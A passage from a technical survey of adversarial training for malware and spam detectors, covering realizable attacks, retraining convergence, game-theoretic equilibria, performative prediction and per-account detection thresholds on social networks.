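Computing time also limits a defender's use of realizable attacks. Altering one real app takes more than 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues reduced this to about one second by calculating in advance how each available edit changes the features, but one pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours. Feature-space attacks took less than a tenth of a second per example. An earlier study by Bostani, Zhao and colleagues, *Level up with ML vulnerability identification*, saved time in a similar way, by generating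 examples in feature space that respect the constraints on real apps.

### Text, botnets and Windows programs

Other studies disagree about whether defenders should train on modelled or real attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two for text classification, botnet detection (botnets are networks of hijacked computers) and malware detection. It found that unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. According to Bostani and colleagues' summary, malware classifiers trained on unrealizable examples withstood realistic attacks less well than those trained on realizable ones.

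In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) worked with detectors that read the bytes of an executable file directly. Training on unrealistic attacks made these detectors robust but considerably reduced their performance on unaltered files.

Tong and colleagues' experiment produced both results, which suggests how some of these findings can be compatible. The structure-based detectors trained on EvadeML did better against EvadeML than those trained on unconstrained feature-space attacks, but against a different attack they usually did worse than detectors trained on a well-constrained model. A study that trains and tests with the same attack or a similar one will tend to favour realizable examples.

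For some products, a simple feature-space model is hardly an option. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a well-known antivirus company's classifier, which classifies programs using reports of what they do when they run. Standard adversarial training could not be applied to it, so they used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to harden it with changes to the programs themselves.

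Another response is to combine detectors that have different weaknesses. *DeepTrust* (2025) passes each Android app through several detectors in turn, and uses adversarial training as one way to make them represent the same app differently. The reasoning is that an app altered to evade one detector will probably also evade the next if the two have similar internal representations.

### When altered and benign files have the same features

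Retraining can succeed only if the features still distinguish altered malware from harmless files. Attackers often spread malware through Adobe Flash, a format for animations and video on websites. Maiorca, Demontis and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* that retraining on altered Flash malware did not always restore detection, because the altered files' feature vectors could be indistinguishable from those of harmless files. As with spam hidden in images, the defender then needs different features.

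A short calculation shows how strict the limit is. Let $P(R)$ be the share of altered malware, and $B(R)$ the share of benign files, whose vectors fall in the region $R$ that a detector labels malicious. Its false positive rate is $B(R)$, and it misses $1-P(R)$ of the altered malware. If $d$ is the largest value that $P(R)-B(R)$ can take for any region, then

$$\text{false positive rate}+\text{miss rate}=1-\big(P(R)-B(R)\big)\ \ge\ 1-d$$

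If the two groups of vectors overlap so much that $d$ is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% must miss at least 89% of the altered malware, however its owner trains it.

RAD can still finish in such a case, but the training data then contains identical vectors with opposite labels. With the hinge loss, each such pair adds at least 2 to the training loss for every classifier, since $\max(0,1-f)+\max(0,1+f)\ge 2$ for any score $f$. The final loss therefore stays high, so the bound guarantees little.

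This happened to some extent in the PDF study. The reverse mimicry attack inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF, and 376 of the resulting files behaved maliciously in the sandbox. SL2013 and Hidost only record common structural paths, and the attack placed its scripts at paths that neither recorded. Reverse mimicry defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML. Holding conserved features fixed during retraining helped, particularly for Hidost, but Tong and colleagues suspected that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

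Android detectors also leave out much of what an app contains. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that most detectors use a fixed vocabulary of features chosen during training, so two apps that differ only outside this vocabulary get the same vector. In a collection of 224,965 apps, a typical vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of only 28% of an app's strings in the training year. In the later test period, 85% of the distinct strings had never occurred in the training year.

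Their detector, MalSets, replaces the fixed vocabulary with a language model that converts any string, including a new one, into a list of numbers. In a linear detector, enough benign features can cancel a malicious one, just as good words do in a spam filter. MalSets instead keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's strings, and its final stage never lowers the score when one of these values rises. An attacker therefore cannot lower the score by adding content.

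Earlier detectors with this property, called monotone, caught less malware because harmless features could not count in an app's favour. One lost about 13% of its detection rate. Herzog and colleagues report that none of the five attack families they tested evaded MalSets, and that it had the highest F1 score of the compared detectors under attack. This protection comes from the form of the classifier, so it requires no generated attacks and does not depend on which additions the defender imagined. But it covers only additions. EvadeML also deletes and swaps objects, and an attacker who can remove or hide an app's malicious features can still lower its score.

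## Convergence, and the cost to ordinary accuracy

Suppose the attack oracle models the spammer perfectly, so that every generated example is a message a real spammer would send. The filter's owner still needs to know whether the retraining loop will stop, whether the filter is safe once it does, and how much legitimate mail it now blocks. These questions need separate answers, because the loop can stop at a useless filter, and a filter can be safe only because it blocks nearly everything.

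### When the loop stops

If the number of possible feature vectors is finite, RAD must stop, because it eventually runs out of new examples to add. It would stop even if the training step picked a filter at random, so the fact that it stops is not evidence that the filter is good.

With continuous features, the attacker can always find a new example. Suppose a filter gives each message a single score and puts its boundary halfway between the highest legitimate score, 3, and the lowest spam score, initially 8. The spammer can reach any score above 3, and each attack falls below the boundary by a tenth of the boundary's distance from 3. The first boundary is 5.5 and the first attack scores 5.25. The next attacks score 4.01, 3.46 and 3.21, each 45% as far above 3 as the one before. Every attack has a new score, so RAD never stops, and spam gets through in every round.

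Li and colleagues allow the loop to end once the parameters hardly change. Stopping then would leave the boundary just above 3, and the spammer would still get under it.

### Stopping while spam still gets through

In the earlier example with one score, the spammer could lower a message's score by at most 4, and RAD ended with a filter that blocked all the spam. Here the spammer can lower it by up to 5.5. As before, legitimate messages score 1, 2 and 3, spam messages score 8 and 9, and the spammer aims for 0.1 below the boundary.

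| Round | Boundary | Spam scoring 8 | Spam scoring 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | passes at 5.4 | passes at 5.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 | passes at 4.1 | passes at 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.55 | passes at 3.45 | passes at 3.5, its lowest possible score |
| 4 | 3.23 | passes at 3.13 | blocked |
| 5 | 3.06 | passes at 2.96 | blocked |

The training data now contain spam at 2.96, below the legitimate message at 3, so every boundary makes at least one mistake. A boundary at 2.48, halfway between 2 and 2.96, stops all the spam, because the first message cannot go below 2.5, but it also blocks one of the three legitimate messages. A boundary at 3.06 delivers all the legitimate mail, but the spammer can send the message at 2.96 again, and that example is already in the data. Neither boundary produces a new example, so RAD stops either way.

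A filter may also be unable to block every disguise at once. For example, a spammer might be able to disguise 100 messages as either invoices or meeting requests. Each disguise gives the spam the same features as a different set of 30 legitimate messages, and the filter's owner will not accept blocking more than 50 legitimate messages. The filter can therefore block either disguise but not both, since that would block 60 legitimate messages.

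If each round of retraining uses only the latest attack, the filter alternates forever between blocking one attack and blocking another. After training on spam invoices, it blocks invoices, so the spammer switches to meeting requests. Retrained on those alone, the filter blocks them but lets invoices through again.

RAD keeps both disguises in the training data and stops in the second round, when the spammer has nothing new to send. Suppose the final filter blocks invoices. It lets through all 100 spam messages as meeting requests and blocks 30 real invoices, for a total of 130 mistakes. A filter that blocked nothing would make only 100. Training still selects the first filter because the data now contain every spam message twice, once in each disguise, so blocking nothing would count as 200 mistakes. RAD's bound remains correct, and the owner should see from the final training loss of 130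 that something is wrong, though not from the fact that the loop has stopped.

### Alternating best responses

Adversarial training of neural networks usually uses only current attacks, so it can alternate too. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) that it may never converge, even for a linear classifier. In their model, the attacker can shift each feature of any item, malicious or benign, by up to $\varepsilon$. Feature $i$ averages $\mu_i$ on malicious items and $-\mu_i$ on benign ones, and the features are independent within each category. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then move its average to zero or beyond.

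Training on unaltered data gives a feature with $\mu=0.01$ a positive weight, so high values count towards "malicious". An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.02$ does best to lower the feature by 0.02 on malicious items, which brings its average there to −0.01, and to raise it by 0.02 on benign items. Training on these attacks makes the weight negative. The attacker then does best to raise the feature on malicious items, to an average of 0.03, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-robust feature can never keep a positive or a negative weight two rounds in a row. When there are enough such features, the classifier as a whole does not converge.

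A test of this used artificial data with one strong feature and about 2,000 weak ones. The strong feature matched the true category 70% of the time, and the attacker could not reverse it. The weak features had the averages in the example above and together identified the category almost perfectly. Alternating training produced a classifier that classified every unaltered item correctly but got every attacked item wrong.

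The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores every non-robust feature. The equilibrium attack moves the average of each of these features to exactly zero, which leaves the classifier nothing to learn from them. A larger shift creates a reversed pattern that the next classifier learns. Balcan and colleagues found a robust classifier by writing the formula for the worst attack into the training loss, so the attack changed along with the weights during training. This classifier was right 70% of the time, with or without an attack.

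On handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was around 80% with the formula and 20% with alternating training. Alternating training did worse when the classifier was trained more thoroughly in each round. With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training was about 10 points less robust with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points less robust with three.

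RAD also trains thoroughly in each round, but it keeps the earlier data. In the example above, the weak feature averages 0.01 on the original malicious items and −0.01 on the first attacks, so its average over both is zero, the same as at the equilibrium. This may partly explain why keeping old examples helps.

### Computing an equilibrium

The owner can try to compute the solution of the game instead of hoping that a loop settles. A Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. But Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that such a game may have no equilibrium or several, and that both sides may do arbitrarily badly if they follow different equilibria. They proved that at least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex, the penalties on large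 weights and on editing are strongly convex, and the available weights and feature vectors form bounded sets without gaps. The last condition rules out yes/no word features. It took two attempts to establish the conditions for a unique equilibrium, because Kanzow found a flaw in the proof that Brückner and Scheffer had published in 2009.

Even a unique equilibrium protects only against a spammer who plays the equilibrium strategy. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) warn owners against relying on the equilibrium if the spammer can test the filter before writing the message, as spammers can. In their game, the owner therefore commits first, as in the game that RAD approximates.

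Such games are usually hard to solve, but one special case has a simple solution. Suppose every sender, honest or not, wants a low score and pays for editing in proportion to the squared distance between the old and new feature vectors. If editing costs everyone the same, each sender lowers the score by the same amount $\kappa$, which depends on the size of the filter's weights. An ordinary SVM tries to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. The Stackelberg solution instead requires

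$$f(x)\ge 1+\kappa\ \text{ for spam},\qquad f(x)\le -1+\kappa\ \text{ for legitimate mail}$$

so that the scores are where the SVM wants them after everyone has edited. The owner needs no generated examples. For the version with squared errors on both sides, Wei and colleagues compared their fast algorithm with two older methods, and the final losses typically agreed to within a millionth.

Brückner and Scheffer tested several such filters on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails. They trained each filter on 400 of the older messages and tested it on later mail, which they divided into 20 periods per collection. Their Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss was significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 69 of the 80 periods and worse in 6. It beat a filter designed for a worst-case opponent by 48 periods to 9, but was almost level with a Nash filter, at 16 to 14. The game-based filters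 gained little on the collection that covered only three months, and in a test on one collection their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

These tests used real spam, so the designers had not written the attacker's strategy. But the senders had adapted to the filters in use at the time and had never seen the ones in the experiment. The results therefore show how well each filter coped with several years of change in spam, not how well it would cope with a spammer who had studied it.

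### Choosing between filters at random

In the example with invoices and meeting requests, choosing at random between the two filters helps, even though neither is any use on its own. Suppose the filter blocks invoices half the time and meeting requests the other half, and the spammer cannot tell which rule is in use. Whichever disguise the spammer uses, an average of 50 spam messages get through, and the filter blocks 30 legitimate ones. That makes 80 mistakes, compared with 100 for no filter and 130 for the filter RAD chose.

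*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist under mild conditions when both the classifier and the attacker may randomise. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, derive the equilibrium when the defender knows how much each attack is worth to the attacker. The defender has to randomise, but only among a few simple rules, each of which blocks everything worth more to an attacker than a certain amount. The attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only the patterns worth the most to it.

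Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who observes many decisions and trains a copy of the filter on them. They proved that if the owner can learn a single fixed classifier efficiently, so can the attacker. Switching at random between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate, by an amount that depends on $\Delta$, the share of items on which the two disagree. Let their error rates be $e_1\ge e_2$, and let the owner give weight $w$ to misleading the attacker and $1-w$ to ordinary accuracy. The best policy is to use each classifier half the time if

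$$w\,\Delta>(1-w)(e_1-e_2)$$

and always to use the more accurate one if the inequality is reversed. With equal weights, error rates of 5% and 2%, and disagreement on 6% of items, the owner should switch at random, because 6% exceeds the difference of 3%. Vorobeychik and Li had expected the probability to shift gradually towards the better classifier, and called the abrupt change surprising. They also found that more training data made the two classifiers more alike, which reduced the benefit of switching.

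In practice, owners also face limits, like the cap of 50 blocked messages in the example. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) handles these in two separate steps. A learning algorithm infers what the attacker wants, then an optimisation program computes near-optimal randomised decisions within those limits.

### Retraining on the data a filter causes

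Many owners generate no attacks and simply retrain on the mail that arrives, which depends partly on the filter they last used. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed this loop for any model that influences its own future data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If $D(\beta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\beta$, each retraining computes

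$$\beta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\beta_t)}\,l(z;\beta)$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if $ks/m$ is below 1. Here the sensitivity $k$ is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, the smoothness $s$ is the fastest the slope of the loss can change, and $m$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $ks/m$, so if this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

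Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, like the filter that alternates between invoices and meeting requests.

Spam filters easily violate these conditions. The hinge loss has a kink, so it is not smooth. In the invoice example, a tiny change to the filter can make all the spam switch disguises at once, so no finite $k$ describes the spammer's response. A large population of spammers with different budgets would probably react more gradually. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when every condition holds, the loop reaches the stable model only in the limit. In practice, the owner stops when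 the weights change by less than a chosen threshold.

A stable model is the best one for the data it causes, but another model might do better by causing data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose that when the predicted chance of heads is $0.5+b$, the true chance is $0.7+0.2b$. The stable prediction is 0.75, which matches the true chance. A prediction of 0.83 is slightly wrong, because the true chance is then 0.77. But the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, the lowest possible, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

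The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most $2Lk/m$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. For a filter whose users or opponents adapt to it, the optimal model is the Stackelberg solution. Under these conditions, an owner who keeps retraining on incoming mail ends up near that solution without modelling the spammer, provided that $k$ is small, meaning that the spammer hardly reacts.

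Including data from earlier rounds can also help retraining converge. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that this method converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and that it can converge faster than the best rate that can be guaranteed with only the latest data.

### Disguises of messages outside the training data

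A filter that blocks every disguise in its training data may still miss disguises of new messages. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that this can happen with any amount of training data if training must choose one classifier from a fixed family.

The idea behind the proof carries over to spam. Suppose every filter in a family blocks all spam in its original form but, for some messages, lets one particular disguise through. No two filters let through the same disguised message. By attacking the training messages, the owner can find a filter that blocks all their disguises, but learns nothing about how it handles disguises of other messages. Montasser and colleagues showed that for any amount of training data, there is a case in which the chosen classifier has at least a one-in-seven chance of failing on more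 than an eighth of new items, even though the family contains a classifier that never fails in that case.

This family is extremely simple by the usual measure, so ordinary learning from it is easy. Its VC dimension, the largest number of items that its members can label in every possible combination, is only 1.

The owner can solve the problem by taking a majority vote of any three filters from the imagined family, since at most one of them misses a given disguise and the other two catch it. Training within the family could not find this combined filter because it is not a member of the family. Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable vote works for every family with a finite VC dimension, although the amount of data it needs may grow exponentially with that dimension.

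*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* builds such a vote from any ordinary learning algorithm by boosting, which trains a series of classifiers, each on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

1. Put every permitted disguise of every training item into a pool, with equal weights.
2. Draw a small sample from the pool according to the weights, and train a classifier on it.
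3. Lower the weight of every example in the pool that this classifier gets right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and let the resulting classifiers vote.

With $n$ examples in the pool, about $112\ln n$ repetitions are enough for at least five ninths of the classifiers to be right on each example. For 1,000 messages with a million disguises each, that is about 2,300 training runs. The full algorithm repeats this procedure on small subsets of the training items and takes a vote over the results, so a small number of original items determines the final classifier. If the classifier is also right on all the disguises of the remaining items, it has probably learned a real pattern, since it could not have memorised them.

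RAD returns a single classifier, so it lacks this protection. If each item has at most $k$ disguises, minimising the worst-case training loss still generalises, given enough data. The amount of data known to be sufficient grows as $k\log k$, while for a vote it grows only slightly faster than $\log k$. With a million disguises, the first amount is about a million times the second, though simple retraining may need far less in practice. Montasser and colleagues did not know whether reducing the amount of data in this way requires a vote.

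In a related problem called robust overfitting, a neural network's accuracy on attacked test items falls late in training while its accuracy on attacked training items keeps rising. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes this to the network memorising non-robust features once the training steps become smaller. Existing equilibrium theory covers only very simple models, so it does not explain robust overfitting.

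### How much ordinary accuracy robustness costs

Robust classifiers can need more data than ordinary ones. According to Montasser and colleagues' 2019 summary, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for certain bell-shaped distributions with $d$ features, a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, whatever $d$ is, but robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d/\log d$. Balcan and colleagues note that researchers have since improved robustness with extra unlabelled data and synthetic data.

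More data cannot help when the attacker can erase the features that ordinary accuracy depends on. Balcan and colleagues' artificial data, modelled on a 2018 construction by Tsipras and colleagues, can be used to calculate the loss. The attacker can give a malicious item weak features that look exactly like those of a benign one. The classifier then has only the strong feature to rely on, which indicates the correct class 70% of the time.

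Suppose that only malicious items are disguised, as in spam filtering. Among items whose weak features look benign, let the detector block a share $b$ of those whose strong feature points to "malicious", and a share $a$ of the rest. The strong feature points to "malicious" for 30% of benign items and for 70% of disguised malicious ones, so

$$\text{false positive rate}=0.3b+0.7a$$

$$\text{detection rate under attack}=0.7b+0.3a\ \le\ \tfrac{7}{3}\times\text{false positive rate}$$

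A detector with a false positive rate of 1% therefore catches at most 2.3% of the disguised items. To catch 70% of them, it has to block at least 30% of benign items. Without an attack, the same features allow almost perfect detection with almost no false positives.

RAD's experiments found no significant loss of this kind. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues penalized their attacker for every change, including those that would make spam identical to legitimate mail. Their main graph of performance on unaltered items is for handwritten digits, which they found far easier to separate into categories than the Enron mail.

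They reported accuracy, precision (the share of blocked items that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items that the classifier blocks). A small rise in false positives barely changes any of these when the two categories are of similar size, yet retraining hurt the PDF detectors most at very low false positive rates. A retrained detector may also catch more malware simply because it blocks more of everything. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold, the score at which it labels an item malicious, so that the original and retrained detectors block the same small share of benign items. The owner could then compare how much unaltered and how much disguised malware each one catches.

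## Why retraining misses network topology

The error counts used so far give every item equal weight. This is reasonable for email spam, because each copy stops in one inbox. On a social network people pass items on, so a missed item can reach a handful of accounts or millions. How far it spreads depends partly on the network topology, the pattern of connections between nodes, which here are user accounts. Yu and colleagues modelled this situation in 2018. In their experiments, adversarial retraining often did worse than adjusting the detector at a single node.

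### What the training loss leaves out

Retraining methods such as RAD fit a classifier by minimizing the sum of its losses on individual items. No term in that sum depends on who posted an item or how many people would see it, so blocking a legitimate post from a popular account counts the same as blocking one from an account with two followers. Generating additional evasive examples adds terms to the sum, but those terms also leave out this information.

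Figures from Facebook show how far a count of items can differ from a count of people reached. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts by US news publishers and "influencers" that were removed around the time of the Capitol riot. Facebook removed 3,843 posts, but the median removal took 21 hours, and by then users had engaged with the posts 3.8 million times. Removal prevented only 21.2% of the engagement that the posts would probably have attracted.

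A network also offers several chances to catch the same item, because a detector can check it at each account it reaches. With one classifier and one threshold for every account, the extra checks add nothing, because an item that passes the first check will pass all the others.

Finally, an attacker on a network chooses where to start as well as what to send, while RAD's attack oracle alters only the content. The starting point can matter a great deal. *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling of misinformation* (2024) simulated the spread of misinformation and ranked accounts by how many others they had "infected". In the simulation, blocking the highest-ranked accounts sharply reduced infections. A real platform that did this would also restrict free expression and lose some of its users' trust.

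### How content spreads in the model

Most earlier models of influence on networks ignored what people were sharing. In the model of Yu and colleagues, each link $e$ has a list of weights $w_e$, and an item with feature vector $x$ crosses the link at a speed that depends on $w_e\cdot x$. The crossing time is random and follows a Rayleigh distribution, which researchers also use for the spread of disease. The probability that the item crosses within time $t$ is

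$$1-\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\,(w_e\cdot x)\big)$$

The item reaches an account if its quickest route there takes no longer than a time window $T$. A detector that labels the item malicious stops it from going further. The influence $\sigma(i,\Theta,x)$ is the expected number of accounts that item $x$ reaches when it starts at account $i$, where $\Theta$ denotes all the detectors' settings.

Suppose a hub is linked to nine other accounts, the leaves, which are not linked to one another. There are no detectors, the time window is 1, and $w_e\cdot x=1$ on every link. An item then has a 39% chance of crossing any one link within the window, but only a 3.4% chance of crossing two in a row. Counting the starting account, it reaches 4.5 accounts on average if it starts at the hub and 1.7 if it starts at a leaf. If an attacker edits the content so that $w_e\cdot x$ doubles, the chance for each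 link rises to 63%, and an item that starts at the hub reaches 6.7 accounts on average.

Real cascades, the chains of reposts that carry an item through a network, often look like this star. *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey, reports that most cascades are shallow, with many accounts around a central one. It also reports that few cascades reach many people. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) measured the average distance between two accounts in the same cascade on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In a large, perfect star this distance is almost 2. The median rose to 2.258 as cascades approached 3,000 reposts, but was only 2.053 for larger ones. The 2020 survey concludes that promotion by organisations or celebrities with many followers is one of the main causes of the largest cascades.

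The starting point does not always matter, however. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulated 240 accounts in six communities and placed harmful content either on the accounts that connect communities or elsewhere. The placement made no difference when accounts influenced only their direct neighbours. Itkin then let harmful content spread onward, so that an account could adopt it once 35% of the accounts influencing it had. Under this rule, starting from the connecting accounts raised the peak share of harmful content from 36.5% to 56.1%. When a single harmful neighbour was enough, the content spread through the network from almost anywhere, and the starting point mattered much less.

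Itkin also tried accounts that had many connections but did not link communities. They spread the content just as well (55.5%), so the number of connections mattered, not the position between communities. These results come from a network with 7.5 times as many links between communities as Itkin's standard one, and he did not test onward spread in the sparser version.

### What the defender and the attacker want

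The defender in the model of Yu and colleagues manages the whole network, and wants legitimate content to spread and malicious content not to. With $D^-$ for the benign items in the data and $D^+$ for the malicious ones, the defender maximises

$$\alpha B-(1-\alpha)M,\qquad\text{where}\quad B=\sum_{i\in V}\,\sum_{x\in D^-}\sigma(i,\Theta,x)\quad\text{and}\quad M=\sum_{x\in D^+}\sigma\big(s,\Theta,z(x)\big)$$

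Here $B$ is the total reach of the benign items, $M$ is the total reach of the attacks, $V$ is the set of accounts, $s$ is the account where the attacker starts, $z(x)$ is the altered version of item $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Benign items can start at any account. This formula replaces the training loss, so each error is weighted by the spread it prevents or permits.

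The formula gives benign items more weight than $\alpha$ suggests, because it adds up a benign item's reach over every possible starting account but counts an attack's reach from only one. In a network of 64 accounts with $\alpha=0.5$, a benign item that always reaches everybody weighs 64 times as much as an attack that also reaches everybody. To give them equal weight, the defender would have to set $\alpha$ to 1/65.

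The attacker chooses a starting account and an altered item together:

$$\max_{i,\,z}\ \sigma(i,\Theta,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and every detector in the network passing } z$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the altered item may differ from the original. If no version within the budget gets past every detector, the attacker sends the original. Requiring the item to get past every detector is unusually strict, since this includes detectors at accounts the item might never reach.

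As in the game behind RAD, the defender commits first. The attacker knows every detector's settings and every link's weights. In the model, an attacker with several equally good attacks picks the one that hurts the defender least. Benfield and colleagues assume the opposite in their pessimistic models.

### Finding a threshold for each account

In the version that Yu and colleagues tested, every account uses the same logistic regression to score each item from 0 to 1, and only the detection threshold differs between accounts. Unlike some classifiers, this one does not receive links as input.

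Because the accounts share one score, an item gets through a chain of them exactly when its score is below the lowest threshold in the chain. Only the strictest account on a route affects the outcome, and the other checks add nothing. The accounts can't make up for one another's mistakes, as detectors that measured different things could.

Setting one threshold affects which attack is best, which in turn affects how good every other threshold is. Yu and colleagues handle this in five steps:

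1. Assume that the defender knows where the attack will start, and work out the tree of routes from that account.
2. Replace the expected number of accounts reached, which has no formula, with a weighted sum of $w_e\cdot z$ over the links in the tree. Links near the start can count for more.
3. Write down the equations that the attacker's best choice of $z$ must satisfy.
4. Use those equations to calculate how a small change in each threshold would alter the attack, and move all the thresholds slightly in the direction that helps the defender. Compute the new best attack and repeat.
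5. Do all this for every possible starting account. Test each resulting set of thresholds against an attacker who may start anywhere, and keep the best set.

Step 4 relies on implicit gradients. There is no formula for the best attack as a function of the thresholds, but the equations from step 3 have to remain true when a threshold changes, and this determines how $z$ must change with it. Suppose the attacker adjusts a single feature $z$, the classifier's log-odds are $\phi z$, and the attacker raises $z$ until the detector is about to react. Then

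$$\phi z=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz}{d\theta}=\frac{1}{\phi\,\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The derivative is $4/\phi$ at a threshold of 0.5. If $\phi=2$, lowering the threshold by 0.01 forces the attacker to lower $z$ by about 0.02. With 57 features and 64 thresholds, the same calculation requires inverting a matrix.

The result is a heuristic, with no guarantee that the thresholds are the best possible. One weakness is that the simplified sum guiding the gradient steps treats each account separately, except that it is zero if the detector at the starting account blocks the item. A block at the hub therefore does not remove the accounts behind it from the total, although stopping onward spread is the main reason to put a strict detector there. Yu and colleagues did measure the finished defences with full simulations of the spread.

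The method also scales badly. Step 5 alone requires 64 × 64 = 4,096 attack computations for every malicious training item, and this number grows with the square of the number of accounts. Some difficulty of this sort is probably unavoidable. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that, in a related game, computing the exact best attack or the exact best fixed defence is NP-hard. On networks small enough to check every configuration, its approximate method came within 3.64% of the optimum on average. Yu and colleagues compared their thresholds with other strategies but not with an exact optimum.

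### A hub and nine leaves

The star network shows what different thresholds can do. Suppose now that every item has time to cross every link unless a detector stops it, and that an account whose detector blocks an item does not count as reached. There are ten legitimate messages, nine scoring 0.2 and one scoring 0.4, and each is equally likely to start at any of the ten accounts. There is also one attack, which scores 0.7, but the attacker can lower its score to 0.45 by editing it.

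| Thresholds | Total reach of the ten legitimate messages | Reach of an attack that must pass every detector | Reach of an attacker who accepts being caught somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.35 everywhere | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 at the hub, 0.5 elsewhere | 90.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 at one leaf, 0.5 elsewhere | 98.1 | 0 | 9 |

The nine low-scoring messages always reach everybody, which accounts for 90 of the total. When only the hub is strict, the message scoring 0.4 reaches an average of 0.9 accounts, because it reaches nobody if it starts at the hub and one account if it starts at a leaf. When only one leaf is strict, the message reaches an average of 8.1 accounts, because it reaches nine accounts from nine of the ten starting points and none from the other.

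The single strict leaf reduces legitimate reach by only 1.9, but it stops the attack completely only under the rule that Yu and colleagues set for the attacker. Under that rule, the attacker sends the original because the edited version would fail at the strict leaf, and the original scores 0.7 and fails everywhere. A real attacker could instead start the edited version at any other account and reach nine of the ten, missing only the strict leaf.

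Against this more sensible attacker, mixing the two thresholds in this example never beats using the better one at every account. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.5 both treat the attack at 0.45 the same way as the legitimate message at 0.4. But the attacker picks the best starting point, while the legitimate message may start anywhere, so any mixture reduces the legitimate message's average reach at least as much as the attack's. If stopping the attack justifies that loss of legitimate reach at some accounts, it justifies the loss at every account.

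A threshold of 0.42 at every account would be better than any of the four rows, because it would pass every legitimate message and block the attack. Retraining could do the same by raising the edited attack's score above 0.5 while keeping the legitimate message's score below it. Network topology matters when the classifier cannot tell the two apart and some errors are inevitable. Retraining would then trade off one blocked message against one missed attack, regardless of how far either would have spread.

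The trade-off shown in the hub's row also occurs in networks of AI agents, which are language-model programs that work together by exchanging messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists network structure among the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads between agents and how hard it is to contain. In tests on star networks, *BlindGuard* (2025) found that cutting a compromised central agent's outgoing links immediately protected most of the other agents. In one case, though, the detector flagged a harmless central agent, and cutting its links stopped it from passing anything on.

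### The experiment on 64 accounts

Yu and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, each with 57 features. They used 3,681 emails to train the logistic regression and the comparison models, 460 to choose the thresholds, and 460 for the final test. They simulated the emails spreading over artificial networks of 64 accounts. Half the networks were scale-free, meaning most accounts have few connections and a few have very many. The others were small-world networks, in which accounts form local clusters but short routes connect distant ones. One small-world setting had about as much clustering as Facebook's friendship network, and another about as much as the power grid of the western United States.

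They compared four defences:

- The baseline used the ordinary logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 at every account.
- Retraining repeatedly added attacked emails to the training data until convergence, then used the new classifier everywhere with a threshold of 0.5.
- The single-threshold strategy kept the ordinary classifier but tuned the threshold at whichever account gave the greatest benefit, using emails that nobody had altered.
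- The full method chose a threshold for every account, as in the five steps above.

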